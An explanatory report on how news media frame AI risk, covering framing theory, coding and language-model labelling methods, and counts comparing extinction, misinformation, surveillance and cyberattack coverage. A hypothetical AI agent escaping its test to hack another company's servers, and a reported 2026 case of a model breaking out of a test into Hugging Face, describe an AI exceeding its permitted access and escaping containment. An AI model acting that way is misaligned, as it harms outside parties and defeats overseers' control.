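# How news and social media frame AI risk: sensational styles, nuclear-weapon comparisons and loss-of-control narratives

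## What is a frame, and how do researchers measure the framing of AI risk?

The dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have become a regular subject of online news, television and social media, especially since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Some stories are about facial recognition cameras or faked recordings of politicians, while others are about human extinction or machines that nobody can switch off. Few readers can check such stories against their own experience, so much of what they think about AI's dangers depends on how other people present them. Communication researchers study this presentation mostly by collecting articles and posts, sorting them into categories and counting how many fall into each. Some also run experiments that show different readers different versions of a story.

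Critics of media coverage of AI risk disagree about what is wrong with it. Some call it science fiction that frightens people for clicks. Others object that talk of extinction crowds out harms AI already causes, or that journalists treat a serious danger as a curiosity. Each complaint includes a factual claim about what the media publish, and whether the evidence supports that claim depends on what researchers count and how they count it.

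### Frames

Most later studies borrow their definition of framing from Entman's *Framing* (1993). A writer frames an issue by selecting certain parts of it and making them more "salient", meaning easier for an audience to notice, find meaning in or remember. This promotes a particular view of the issue. Entman lists four functions of a frame: defining a problem, diagnosing its cause, passing a moral judgement and suggesting a remedy.

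Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself using other software. The company intends to isolate the test from the internet, but an engineer gets a setting wrong, and the agent breaks into another firm's servers while pursuing its task. Two editors then write headlines about the incident.

| Function | "Rogue AI escapes test and hacks into company" | "AI firm's careless test led to break-in at another company" |
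|---|---|---|
| Problem | A machine has slipped out of human control | A business has harmed an outsider |
| Cause | The abilities and behaviour of the AI | A wrong setting that nobody checked |
| Moral judgement | The technology is dangerous, and building it is reckless | The firm was negligent and owes its victim something |
| Remedy | Restrain or halt such systems | Fines, liability, inspections |

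Both headlines are defensible on the facts, and they differ largely in what they leave out. The first omits the company, and the second omits the agent's own conduct, which a safety researcher would most want to know about. Entman holds that such omissions can guide an audience as much as what a text includes. He also notes that a text need not perform all four functions. Headlines rarely suggest a remedy, so the bottom row of the table shows what a reader would infer or find further down the page.

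To show that presentation can influence people, Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked volunteers to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as leaving 400 to die. News frames can differ in more than wording. The two headlines above stress different facts, whereas Kahneman and Tversky reworded the same one. Readers also bring their own ideas to a text, so its frame may not affect them, and researchers need experiments to find out how alarming stories influence readers.

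### Attention, tone and drama

Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar argue that scholars use "framing" so broadly that the term covers many media effects and explains almost none of them. It helps to distinguish framing from agenda setting, sentiment and sensationalism.

Agenda setting is the influence of news on which issues people think important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, published by McCombs and Shaw in 1972, tested this idea. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues, and coded the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that served the town. The correlation between the media's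 emphasis on the issues and the voters' ranking was 0.967. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that this did not prove influence, since a correlation cannot show whether voters followed the media or the media followed voters. Applied to AI, agenda setting concerns whether people worry about cyberattacks at all, while framing concerns whether they blame the machine or the company.

Sentiment is whether a text's tone is positive, neutral or negative. Both invented headlines are negative, so a sentiment score would not distinguish them. Entman objected in 1993 to researchers who "simply tote up" positive and negative messages and then draw conclusions about a text's meaning. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, avoid this mistake by recording both the tone of each article and the lesson it conveys. They found that much, but not all, of the caution in North American stories about AI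 came with a negative tone.

Sensationalism is presentation that raises emotion or drama beyond what the reported facts support. It is harder to measure than tone because it depends on how the coverage compares with the facts. A headline about human extinction may accurately report what a scientist told a parliament, while a calm article may overstate a laboratory result. Counting frightening words gives a rough indicator, but to establish sensationalism, researchers have to check the coverage against the original event or paper.

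### The social amplification of risk

A theory of how alarm grows or fades came from research on nuclear accidents and chemical waste. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern. It treats news of a danger as a signal, an idea borrowed from communications engineering. The signal passes through "stations" such as scientists, agencies, news media, campaign groups and circles of friends. Each station drops some of what it receives, strengthens or weakens the rest, and sends on a new message. For AI, a reporter might pick out the strangest result from a company's safety test. That result might then pass into a headline, thousands of posts and a politician's speech.

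Kasperson and colleagues name four properties of information that tend to strengthen the signal: its volume, how much experts dispute it, its dramatization, and the symbols attached to it, such as the mushroom cloud in debates about nuclear energy. Their example of dramatization is the headline "Thousands Dead!" after the Chernobyl reactor accident. Stations can also weaken a signal. In the 1980s, indoor radon and smoking killed people but attracted little public interest. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, point out that newsrooms weaken the signal when they play down a risk or do not cover it.

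The original article preceded social media. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, add platforms to the list of stations and cite an experiment in which messages became shorter and less accurate as they passed along a chain of ten people. They also stress that it is a framework and not a theory, which is fair, since it organises past events better than it predicts new ones. An older criticism is that the framework treats the experts' estimate as the true risk and everything after it as distortion. The 1988 article denied this, but the objection is especially strong for AI, because experts disagree widely about whether extinction is a realistic danger. Without an agreed estimate of the risk, a researcher can show that a message grew more alarming between two stations, but not that the public ended up more alarmed than it should be.

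### The kinds of risk

Studies of coverage compare several dangers, but their categories do not match exactly. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Surveillance* is the use of AI to watch, identify or track people. *Misinformation* is false or misleading content, whether someone made it to deceive or a chatbot produced it by mistake. A *cyberattack* is an attempt to break into, disrupt or damage computer systems. Surveillance, misinformation and cyberattacks usually count as immediate harms, which are harms that AI already causes or can cause now.

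People can lose control of an AI system without going extinct. In the invented incident, the agent escaped its test and compromised one company. People could also cause extinction without losing control, by using an obedient AI to build a catastrophic weapon. A cyberattack may be the work of a criminal with an AI tool or of an agent that nobody told to attack, and the second case is also a loss of control.

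Coders have to assign such cases to a category, and their choice affects the totals. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorts the harms mentioned in thousands of news articles into 31 categories. Its existential category covers the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so it is wider than some definitions. It also includes loss of control that leads to war, while loss of control over the financial system falls under economic risk. Surveillance has no category of its own and would be split between privacy and authoritarian use. The category totals therefore don't show how often the news mentions loss of control or surveillance.

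### Collecting and coding the texts

Researchers start by choosing keywords, a period and a set of outlets, and each choice excludes some coverage. Piper and Pearman searched 12 news organisations for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and got 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. Filtering for articles about artificial intelligence left 8,924. Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues (2026), in *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*, required the keyword in the headline, which removes passing mentions but also excludes stories whose headlines say only "chatbot". Paywalls also limit what researchers can analyse. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only 26% of the 163,314 articles they had selected. Bryce and colleagues warn that searching for a single topic can make it look more prominent than it is, because the search doesn't cover the rest of the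 news.

Human coders work from a codebook, a written list of categories with definitions and rules for doubtful cases. Frost and Carter (2020), in *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI*, used eight frames that the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet devised for science news. One of them, "Pandora's box", covers catastrophe and runaway science. Frost and Carter sampled 42 days, choosing six at random for each day of the week so that weekly patterns in the news wouldn't skew their sample.

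Two people then code the same texts independently, to see whether the codebook produces the same answer in different hands. Simple agreement flatters the result. Frost and Carter agreed on 89% of their decisions about the first 25 articles, but when a frame is rare, two coders who tick "absent" every time will nearly always agree. Their score after a correction for chance, Cohen's kappa, was 0.66. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and also works with more coders and with missing answers:

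alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If coders disagree on 10% of items and chance would produce 50% disagreement, alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50, or 0.80. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.80 is good and about 0.67 is the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

Bucchi and colleagues calculated alpha for each of Entman's functions on a sample of 30 headlines and got 0.84 for the problem, 0.79 for the cause, 0.68 for the moral judgement and 0.67 for the remedy. Coders can therefore agree fairly well on the problem in a story but much less well on the moral judgement, which is often the interesting part of a story about AI risk. Deng and Matthes (2023), in *Utopian or dystopian?*, recommend coding each element separately and then using a statistical procedure to group the articles in which the same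 elements occur together. This is more reliable than asking a coder to recognise a whole frame at a glance.

Critical discourse analysis relies on close reading of a small number of texts rather than counting. The analyst studies how language distributes power and responsibility by looking at who is the subject of the verb, which metaphors recur, whom the journalist quotes and which assumptions go unstated. In "Rogue AI escapes test", the machine is the subject, and "escapes" implies a prisoner with a will of its own. Close reading catches things that a codebook misses, but it cannot show how common they are, and another analyst might choose other texts or read the same ones differently.

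### Topic models and language models

Software makes much larger samples possible. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts, without the researcher supplying any categories. Bucchi and colleagues removed very rare and very common words from 1,466 articles and then applied latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that treats every article as a mixture of topics and every topic as a list of words with probabilities. They tried between 2 and 15 topics and chose the number using statistical measures of fit. Three researchers then named each topic after reading its 30 most probable words and five typical articles. However, a topic is only a stand-in for a frame. The method ignores word order, and full stories under the two invented headlines would share most of their vocabulary ("agent", "test", "servers", "company"), so it might well put them in the same topic.

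Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can follow a written definition. Allaham and colleagues gave the model GPT-4o a definition of an "impact" of AI and asked it whether each article described one. To check the answers, one of the researchers labelled 300 articles by hand. Measured against those labels, the model had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.83. Precision is the share of the articles flagged by the model that deserve the flag, and recall is the share of deserving articles that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

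F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.81 × 0.83 ÷ 1.64 ≈ 0.82

The published figures average the scores for "yes" and "no" answers. This matters because 77% of the articles contained an impact, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 0.87 on the "yes" answers alone.

If 100 articles in 1,000 mention extinction, a model with the same precision and recall finds 83 of them and misses 17. It flags about 102 articles in total, because only 81% of those it flags mention extinction. The total is nearly right because the 19 wrongly flagged articles almost offset the 17 missed ones. In general, the model's count divided by the true count equals recall divided by precision, and a good F1 does not guarantee that this ratio is near 1. When Allaham and colleagues had GPT-4o sort harms into categories, it scored a higher F1 on existential risk, 0.84, but with a precision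 of 0.75 and a recall of 0.95. At those rates, it overcounts existential risk by about a quarter.

The problem is worse for rare subjects. If only 10 of 1,000 articles mention extinction and the model still wrongly flags about 2% of the others, it flags about 21 articles wrongly and 8 correctly, so its total of 29 is about three times the true number. A score from a sample full of extinction stories is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the model is on ordinary news, where such stories are rare.

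An F1 score also measures agreement with whoever made the labels, which in the test on 300 articles was one person. It doesn't show where the errors fall. If a model misses more extinction stories in tabloids than in broadsheets, its errors will create a false difference between the two or hide a real one. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. With the best models they tried, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. The figure passed 65% in some set-ups for classifying ideology and frames, and wrong conclusions were no less likely on tasks where human coders agreed closely. Results close to the threshold of statistical significance were the most likely to be wrong, so a large gap between two kinds of coverage is more trustworthy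 than a narrow one.

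## How much coverage is about extinction or loss of control, compared with surveillance, misinformation and cyberattacks?

Two large counts of English-language online news from January 2022 to October 2024 suggest that extinction is a small part of coverage of AI's dangers. In the larger count, about 7% of the articles that mentioned a harm from AI mentioned human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Two and a half times as many mentioned deception, and nearly twice as many mentioned privacy. Cyberattacks are an exception, since online crime committed with AI seems to have come up less often than extinction. Neither count has a separate category for loss of control or surveillance, so part of the comparison rests on rougher estimates.

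### The count in 27 countries

The larger count comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. Allaham and colleagues searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for 41 terms, including "artificial intelligence", "chatbot", "deepfake", "facial recognition" and "driverless car". They kept only national news outlets and excluded any that a rating website classed as questionable, conspiratorial or satirical, so the count may miss some of the wildest stories. This gave them 42,853 readable articles from 168 websites, 43% of them American.

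GPT-4o picked out the articles that described an effect of AI, then wrote a one-sentence summary of each harm it found. It produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles, about three per article, and sorted them into categories.

Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles, making it the fifth most common of six risk groups. The most common group, which the researchers call societal risk, appeared in 50.6% and includes economic harm, such as lost jobs or unstable markets (25.3%), and deception and manipulation (18.5%). Legal and rights-related risks appeared in 32.9%, including privacy (13.6%) and discrimination (13.0%). Cognitive risks, such as relying too heavily on chatbots, appeared in 14.2%, unsafe content, such as hate speech and sexual images, in 8.3%, and environmental damage in 1.9%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several harms.

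These figures count mentions, so a long feature about extinction counts the same as an article about chatbots in schools that brings up extinction in its last paragraph. They also don't account for how many people read each article. The 7% therefore doesn't measure existential risk's share of column inches or of readers' attention. Within those limits, the numbers support Allaham and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk is a small but not entirely insignificant part of the coverage, and that journalists have mostly written about more immediate harms.

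### Seven per cent of what?

The 7.24% is a share of the articles that report a harm, and it amounts to about 1,180 articles. Those articles make up 3.6% of the 32,439 in which GPT-4o found some effect of AI, good or bad, and 2.8% of all the articles collected. If harms are counted instead of articles, 1,647 of the 47,731 summaries (3.5%) were existential. All four percentages describe the same coverage, so how common extinction looks depends on which one a writer cites.

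Comparisons between risks are safer, because the ratio between two risks stays the same whichever group of articles one divides by. Deception appeared in about 3,020 articles (7.0% of everything collected) and privacy in about 2,220 (5.2%). Deception came up about two and a half times as often as existential risk.

The true existential figure is probably a little lower. If GPT-4o overcounted by about a quarter throughout, as it did in the researchers' test, the count would fall from 1,180 articles to about 930, or 5.7% of the articles reporting a harm and 2.2% of the whole collection. This correction is approximate because the test included only 38 existential summaries and measured errors in summaries rather than in articles.

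The published prompt also seems to contain an error. It pairs the label "existential_threats" with a definition about unequal access to AI, which belongs to the ethics category. If GPT-4o received the prompt in this form, it must have relied on the label rather than the definition, because it still identified 36 of the 38 summaries that the researchers had classified as existential.

### What the categories hide

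Allaham and colleagues grouped their 31 detailed categories into 12 broad ones but analysed only the six in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the examples the researchers had labelled themselves. GPT-4o's average F1 score across all the categories was 0.60. The six dropped categories hold 15,449 summaries, about a third of the total. They include false statements that chatbots make by mistake, attacks on AI systems, and the concentration of power in a few companies. The headline results therefore omit a good part of what most people would call misinformation, and some of the cyberattacks.

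A different error inflates the counts for the remaining categories. The researchers coded 1,060 summaries by hand and judged that 97 described no real harm. GPT-4o labelled only 5% of these correctly and assigned nearly all the rest to a risk category.

The hand-coded summaries allow a more direct comparison of the dangers. Two researchers independently labelled the summaries using all the detailed categories and agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.97). No category matches surveillance or misinformation exactly, but adding up the closest ones gives a rough ranking.

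| Danger | Nearest categories (number of summaries) | Total | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Deception and manipulation (100), chatbot errors and low-quality content (54), political use (37) | 191 | 18.0% |
| Surveillance | Privacy (72), authoritarian use (15) | 87 | 8.2% |
| Cyberattacks | Security of AI systems (29), criminal activities (11) | 40 | 3.8% |
| Extinction or collapse | Existential (38) | 38 | 3.6% |

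The misinformation total is five times the extinction total, although it includes some fraud, which the researchers classify as deception. The surveillance total is probably too high, because the privacy category also covers leaked data and cloned voices. Only 15 summaries concerned governments using AI for authoritarian ends.

Extinction or collapse appeared in 38 summaries, while online crime committed with AI appeared in only 11. Cyberattacks look as common as extinction only when attacks on AI systems are counted together with attacks that use AI. Given the sample size, the true share probably lies between 2.6% and 4.9% for extinction or collapse and between 0.6% and 1.9% for online crime, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2024, the news probably did talk more about extinction than about AI-assisted hacking, but it did not talk more about extinction than about misinformation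 or privacy.

Even the hand-coded sample doesn't show how much coverage is about loss of control. The researchers filed some warnings about uncontrollable AI under existential risk, along with warnings about misalignment, where an AI system's goals conflict with human goals or values. A story about an agent that escapes its test and damages one company would fit better under security or safety.

### The count in six countries

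*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study, sorts similar news into different categories. It draws on 31,252 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and identifies 12,385 that reported a harm. Its period, database and search terms are nearly the same as those of the 27-country study. The two samples probably share many articles, so agreement between the studies only weakly confirms the findings of either.

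The categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk into seven domains, each with several subdomains. GPT-4o sorted summaries into the seven domains much more accurately than into the earlier categories, with an average F1 score of 0.90 on 300 summaries that the researchers had labelled. However, the paper's appendix reprints the prompt from the 27-country study instead of one with the MIT categories, so outsiders cannot check the prompt wording that produced that score.

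The table gives the share of each country's harm-reporting articles that mention each domain.

| Domain | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37% | 37% | 29% | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31% | 38% | 35% | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | 21% | 16% | 21% | 26% | 24% |
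| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20% | 19% | 15% | 14% | 21% | 18% |
| Misinformation | 20% | 18% | 16% | 22% | 15% | 19% |
| Privacy and security | 14% | 15% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 15% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 6% | 8% |

For all six countries together, malicious use comes to 33%, misinformation and AI system safety to 19% each, and privacy and security to 15%. "AI system safety" is broader than loss of control. It covers AI that pursues its own goals and AI with dangerous capabilities, but also AI that doesn't work well (such as a chatbot that cannot do arithmetic), AI whose decisions nobody can explain, and the question of whether AI systems have welfare or rights. The 19% therefore can't be read as the share of articles about AI slipping out of control.

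"Misinformation" is equally misleading as a label. It covers falsehoods that AI produces or spreads inadvertently, as well as the loss of a shared picture of reality. Deliberate propaganda falls under malicious use, in the same subdomain as surveillance. The two studies therefore scatter the dangers in different ways:

| Danger | Where it falls in the 27-country study | Where it falls in the six-country study |
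|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Existential risk | No category of its own: AI system safety, or malicious use if people cause it with AI |
| Loss of control | Mostly existential risk; economic risk if it affects finance | AI system safety; human-computer interaction if people hand over their decisions |
| Surveillance | Privacy or authoritarian use | Malicious use; privacy and security if a system leaks or infers personal data |
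| Misinformation | Deception, political use or chatbot errors | Malicious use if deliberate, misinformation if not |
| Cyberattacks | Criminal activities if AI is the tool, security if it is the target | Malicious use if AI is the tool, privacy and security if it is the target |

The malicious-use domain also includes weapons, fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images. In the hand-coded summaries from the 27-country study, deception outnumbered online crime nine to one, so most of the domain's 33% probably concerned fakes and manipulation rather than hacking.

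Neither study publishes separate figures for extinction, loss of control, surveillance, misinformation and cyberattacks. The hand-coded sample comes closest, but it is small. Allaham and colleagues gave GPT-4o the definitions of the MIT subdomains, which separate misaligned AI from unreliable AI, and cyberattacks from fraud, but they reported the results only by broader domain. Even results by subdomain would have combined surveillance and disinformation. Both studies cover only news websites, and social media posts might show a different balance.

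### Differences between countries

In the 27-country study, existential risk was most prominent in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9% of the articles reporting a harm. The share was 6.7% in North America and lowest in Africa. Societal risks were the most common category in every region, followed by legal and rights-related risks. African outlets had the highest share of societal risks (55.6%), and outlets in Oceania had the highest share of legal and rights-related risks (38.3%).

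Allaham and colleagues found that the differences between their six countries were larger than chance would produce in every domain except privacy and security. The figure for AI system safety was 20% in the United States and 14% in Australia. South African outlets mentioned socioeconomic harm much more often than malicious use, while British outlets mentioned the two about equally often. The researchers suggest that the importance of social justice in African debates could explain the South African pattern, but they say they lack the local expertise to know.

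Although the samples are labelled by country, they cover only part of each country's news. The Israeli sample has 266 articles, 71% of them from the *Jerusalem Post*, and the South African sample has 206, 72% of them from the *Daily Maverick*. Israel's 21% for AI system safety is based on 57 articles and could easily be 17% or 26% in a larger sample. Both studies include only English-language news, so their results for India, Israel and South Africa leave out much of what people there read.

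### Left and right

Right-wing outlets mention extinction somewhat more often than left-wing ones. Allaham and colleagues grouped outlets using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, a website that classifies news sources by political leaning. They found existential risk in 9.1% of articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those from left-biased ones. Environmental harm was more common in left-biased outlets, appearing in 2.4% of their articles compared with 0.7% in right-biased outlets. Outlets near the political centre mentioned almost every risk less often than those at either end.

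A difference of 2.3 percentage points is small enough for labelling errors to matter, and the researchers report no significance test for it. Some of the regional comparisons are weaker still. Among articles from right-biased outlets in Oceania, 23.1% mentioned existential risk, the highest share for any region and leaning, and 61.5% mentioned societal risks. These percentages match three and eight articles out of 13, so the highest share may come from only three articles.

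In the six-country study, American outlets on the right mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their harm-reporting articles, against 36.2% on the left, and discrimination and toxicity in 36.1%, against 24.9%. They mentioned socioeconomic harm less often, in 25.7%, against 36.7% on the left. The examples that Allaham and colleagues quote show that left and right often had different harms in mind within the same category, so the right's higher figures don't show that it worried more about hackers and racist algorithms. On the right, malicious use often meant using AI to "push a leftist agenda" or to censor conservatives, and a typical case of misrepresentation was an image generator that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. On the left, malicious use meant spreading far-right propaganda and conspiracy theories about voter fraud. Left-biased outlets illustrated discrimination with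 mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour, and with police who arrested a woman eight months pregnant because facial recognition had wrongly identified her as a carjacking suspect.

The two sides also wrote differently about AI system safety. Left-biased outlets tended to stress that AI is unreliable, for example that ChatGPT's safeguards are crude and easy to break. Right-biased outlets concentrated on AI that could cause mass harm, wipe out humanity or take control of civilisation. The total for AI system safety therefore combines articles that could make readers think AI is too weak with articles that could make them think it is too strong.

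These contrasts call for caution because the researchers had GPT-4o summarise the harms in its own words. The quoted phrases probably come from those summaries, so they may be stronger or milder than the original language. The right-biased group is also small, at about 460 articles, and more than half come from two websites, *Hot Air* and *NewsBusters*. *NewsBusters* exists to expose liberal bias in the media, which would explain some of the complaints that chatbots recommend left-wing newspapers. Older British research that Allaham and colleagues cite is also mixed. Brennen and colleagues found in 2018 that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy, but Roe and Perkins later found no strong polarisation in headlines about AI.

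### What has happened since October 2024

Both counts run from eleven months before the release of ChatGPT to October 2024, and neither study gives shares by month, so a few weeks of intense coverage of extinction would hardly show in the totals. Someone who followed the news only during such weeks would get a very different impression from the averages, and it would be accurate for those weeks.

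The subject matter has changed too. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Axios recalled in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). That was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, so giving each harm a single label would miss part of what happened. Extinction coverage surged in September 2026. The 7% figure covers 2022 to 2024 and can't be used to describe the news today.

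### Is the coverage out of proportion?

Critics who call the coverage disproportionate need to say what it should be proportional to. Neither likelihood nor severity works alone. If newspapers allocated space by likelihood, an accident with a 90% chance of killing 100 people would get 900 times as much as a catastrophe with a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people. If they allocated it by severity, the catastrophe would get 80 million times as much as the accident.

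Multiplying the number of deaths by their probability gives the expected number of deaths, which is 90 for the accident and 8 million for the catastrophe. This is a better measure of what is at stake, but coverage in proportion to it would still give the catastrophe about 89,000 times as much space. The catastrophe's figure also depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows well. If that probability is 0.001%, the expected deaths fall to 80,000.

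Readers also want to learn from the news what happened yesterday and whether they can protect themselves. A report about a new scam can help people avoid it, while the hundredth report of the same extinction warning adds little, even if the warning is right. No formula gives the correct share of coverage, but one can still compare the media's priorities with those of people who study the risks.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the 24 subdomains of the same MIT taxonomy, which makes their results a convenient comparison. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34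 and 163 people rated each one.

For every risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as now, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The scale published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, gives a total surveillance state as an example of catastrophic harm to privacy.

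The next table compares the experts' business-as-usual estimates with the shares of news coverage in the six-country study. The misalignment estimate of 17% is calculated from the survey's finding that precautions would lower it by 8 points, to 9%.

| Domain | Share of harm-reporting articles, 2022–2024 | Average estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030, for risks within the domain |
|---|---|---|
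| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36% | Power centralisation 18.0%, competitive dynamics 16.6% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33% | Weapons and cyberattacks 21.0% |
| AI system safety | 19% | Dangerous capabilities 21.5%, misalignment about 17% |
| Misinformation | 19% | False information 12.8% |

Dividing one column by the other makes no sense, but comparing how they rank the risks is informative. The experts gave dangerous capabilities about the same chance of catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks, and misalignment a slightly lower chance. News outlets mentioned AI system safety little more than half as often as malicious use, and some of the safety coverage was about AI that was merely unreliable. By this measure, the news from 2022 to 2024 if anything gave too little space to catastrophic AI failures.

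Cyberattacks may also have received less coverage than expert concern would suggest. When Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to name the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and the subdomain combining disinformation and surveillance with 22.1%. In the hand-coded news sample, online crime with AI made up only 1% of the harms. Timing could explain part of this gap, since the experts answered a year or more after the articles appeared.

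In the same survey, experts ranked risks differently depending on the question. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among their concerns but only 20th by expected severity, so an editor who followed their concerns would cover it far more than one who followed their severity ratings. The order is different again in research. Allaham and colleagues note that misinformation ranks last of the seven domains in the documents behind the MIT repository, appearing in 46% of them, while the news gave it a larger role.

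The experts' percentages may not reflect the true risk. The survey team warns that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The averages also hide sharp disagreement about how likely catastrophe is. The survey had no separate category for extinction. Its top level of physical harm runs from a million deaths to an existential threat, so experts who feared a terrible pandemic and experts who feared the end of humanity would have assigned their points to the same level. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Compared with those estimates, 7% of harm-reporting articles might seem like a lot.

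The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but these estimates don't mean that disaster is nearly certain. If the 18 risks were independent and each stood at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues reject this reading because the same event could count under several risks and one catastrophe could make another more likely. Peter Slattery, one of the survey's core researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that "we're not saying these things are definitely going to happen".

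Axios's story about the survey changed the meaning of its result. It opened with a one-in-five chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons capabilities or causing "mass harm that could kill millions". The experts' figure also covers outcomes in which nobody dies but losses exceed $100 billion, and Axios gave this full definition a few paragraphs later. The survey team's own summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, puts deaths and financial losses side by side. Leaving the losses out of the opening matters because the financial threshold is easier to reach. The team originally set it at $10 billion and raised it after finding that some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

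Axios also wrote that the chances of catastrophe stayed above 10% even with precautions, but that is true of only three of the five risks it listed. Competitive dynamics fell to 7%, and false information is not among the risks that stayed above 10%. Axios presented its list as the five risks with the highest probabilities of catastrophe, when it was the five with the highest average severity. In a ranking by probability, misalignment, the risk closest to loss of control, would have replaced false information on the list, at about 17% compared with 12.8%. The article thus made the survey's findings sound deadlier than they were.

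## Is coverage of AI sensational, and has it become more alarmed?

Popular English-language news about AI was mostly favourable before the release of ChatGPT and became more alarmed afterwards, while the press in at least one country, Chile, seems to have moved the other way. Researchers have variously called the coverage positive and business-led, increasingly alarmed, or cautious, but most of their findings are consistent once one accounts for the different years, outlets and kinds of evidence they studied. It is harder to judge whether the coverage is sensational, because the large studies measure tone and vocabulary and don't check stories against the facts. Individual stories can be checked, and comparing the Axios article about the expert survey with the survey itself shows that the article overstated its source.

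### Before ChatGPT

In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), Chuan, Tsai and Cho coded 399 articles that five American newspapers published between January 2009 and September 2018. They sampled in proportion to each paper's output, so well over half of the articles came from the *New York Times*. Business came up in 66% of the articles, and 65% cited someone from a company, more than twice the share that cited a scientist. Benefits appeared in 53% and risks in 48%, but threats were the main topic of only about 9%.

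The list of risks also included AI's shortcomings, which were among the risks journalists mentioned most. An article about a translation program that garbles sentences would therefore count as coverage of risk, although it would reassure a reader who feared that machines were about to take over. Chuan and colleagues also rated how specifically the articles described each risk and benefit. The articles were more specific about misuse, lost jobs and lost privacy than about any benefit, but they were vague about threats to human existence and "runaway" AI.

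Concern was already growing before ChatGPT. The number of negative articles increased as coverage expanded, especially in 2018, and the share of articles that raised ethical questions rose from 8% in 2017 to 27% in 2018. Bárbara Mota, who analysed 6,829 articles from twelve newspapers, also says the coverage first turned political in 2018, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026). That year, the Cambridge Analytica scandal drew attention to the use of algorithms in elections.

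*Media representations of artificial intelligence* (Brause and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 studies of AI in the media. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, quotes its conclusion that most of this research had found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". By contrast, he writes, several computer scientists complained to him privately that coverage was relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". The review is good evidence against that complaint for the years before ChatGPT, but it doesn't amount to 30 independent tests. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) notes that the *New York Times* is the dominant source of data in six of the most comprehensive earlier studies.

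*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) also describes cautious coverage from before ChatGPT. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen coded 208 articles published in three American dailies between July 2021 and June 2022 by whether each focused more on AI's drawbacks or its benefits.

| Newspaper | Articles | Mostly costs | Neither | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 48 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
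| *New York Times* | 60 | 43% | 18% | 38% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 27% | 15% | 58% |
| All three | 208 | 37% | 17% | 46% |

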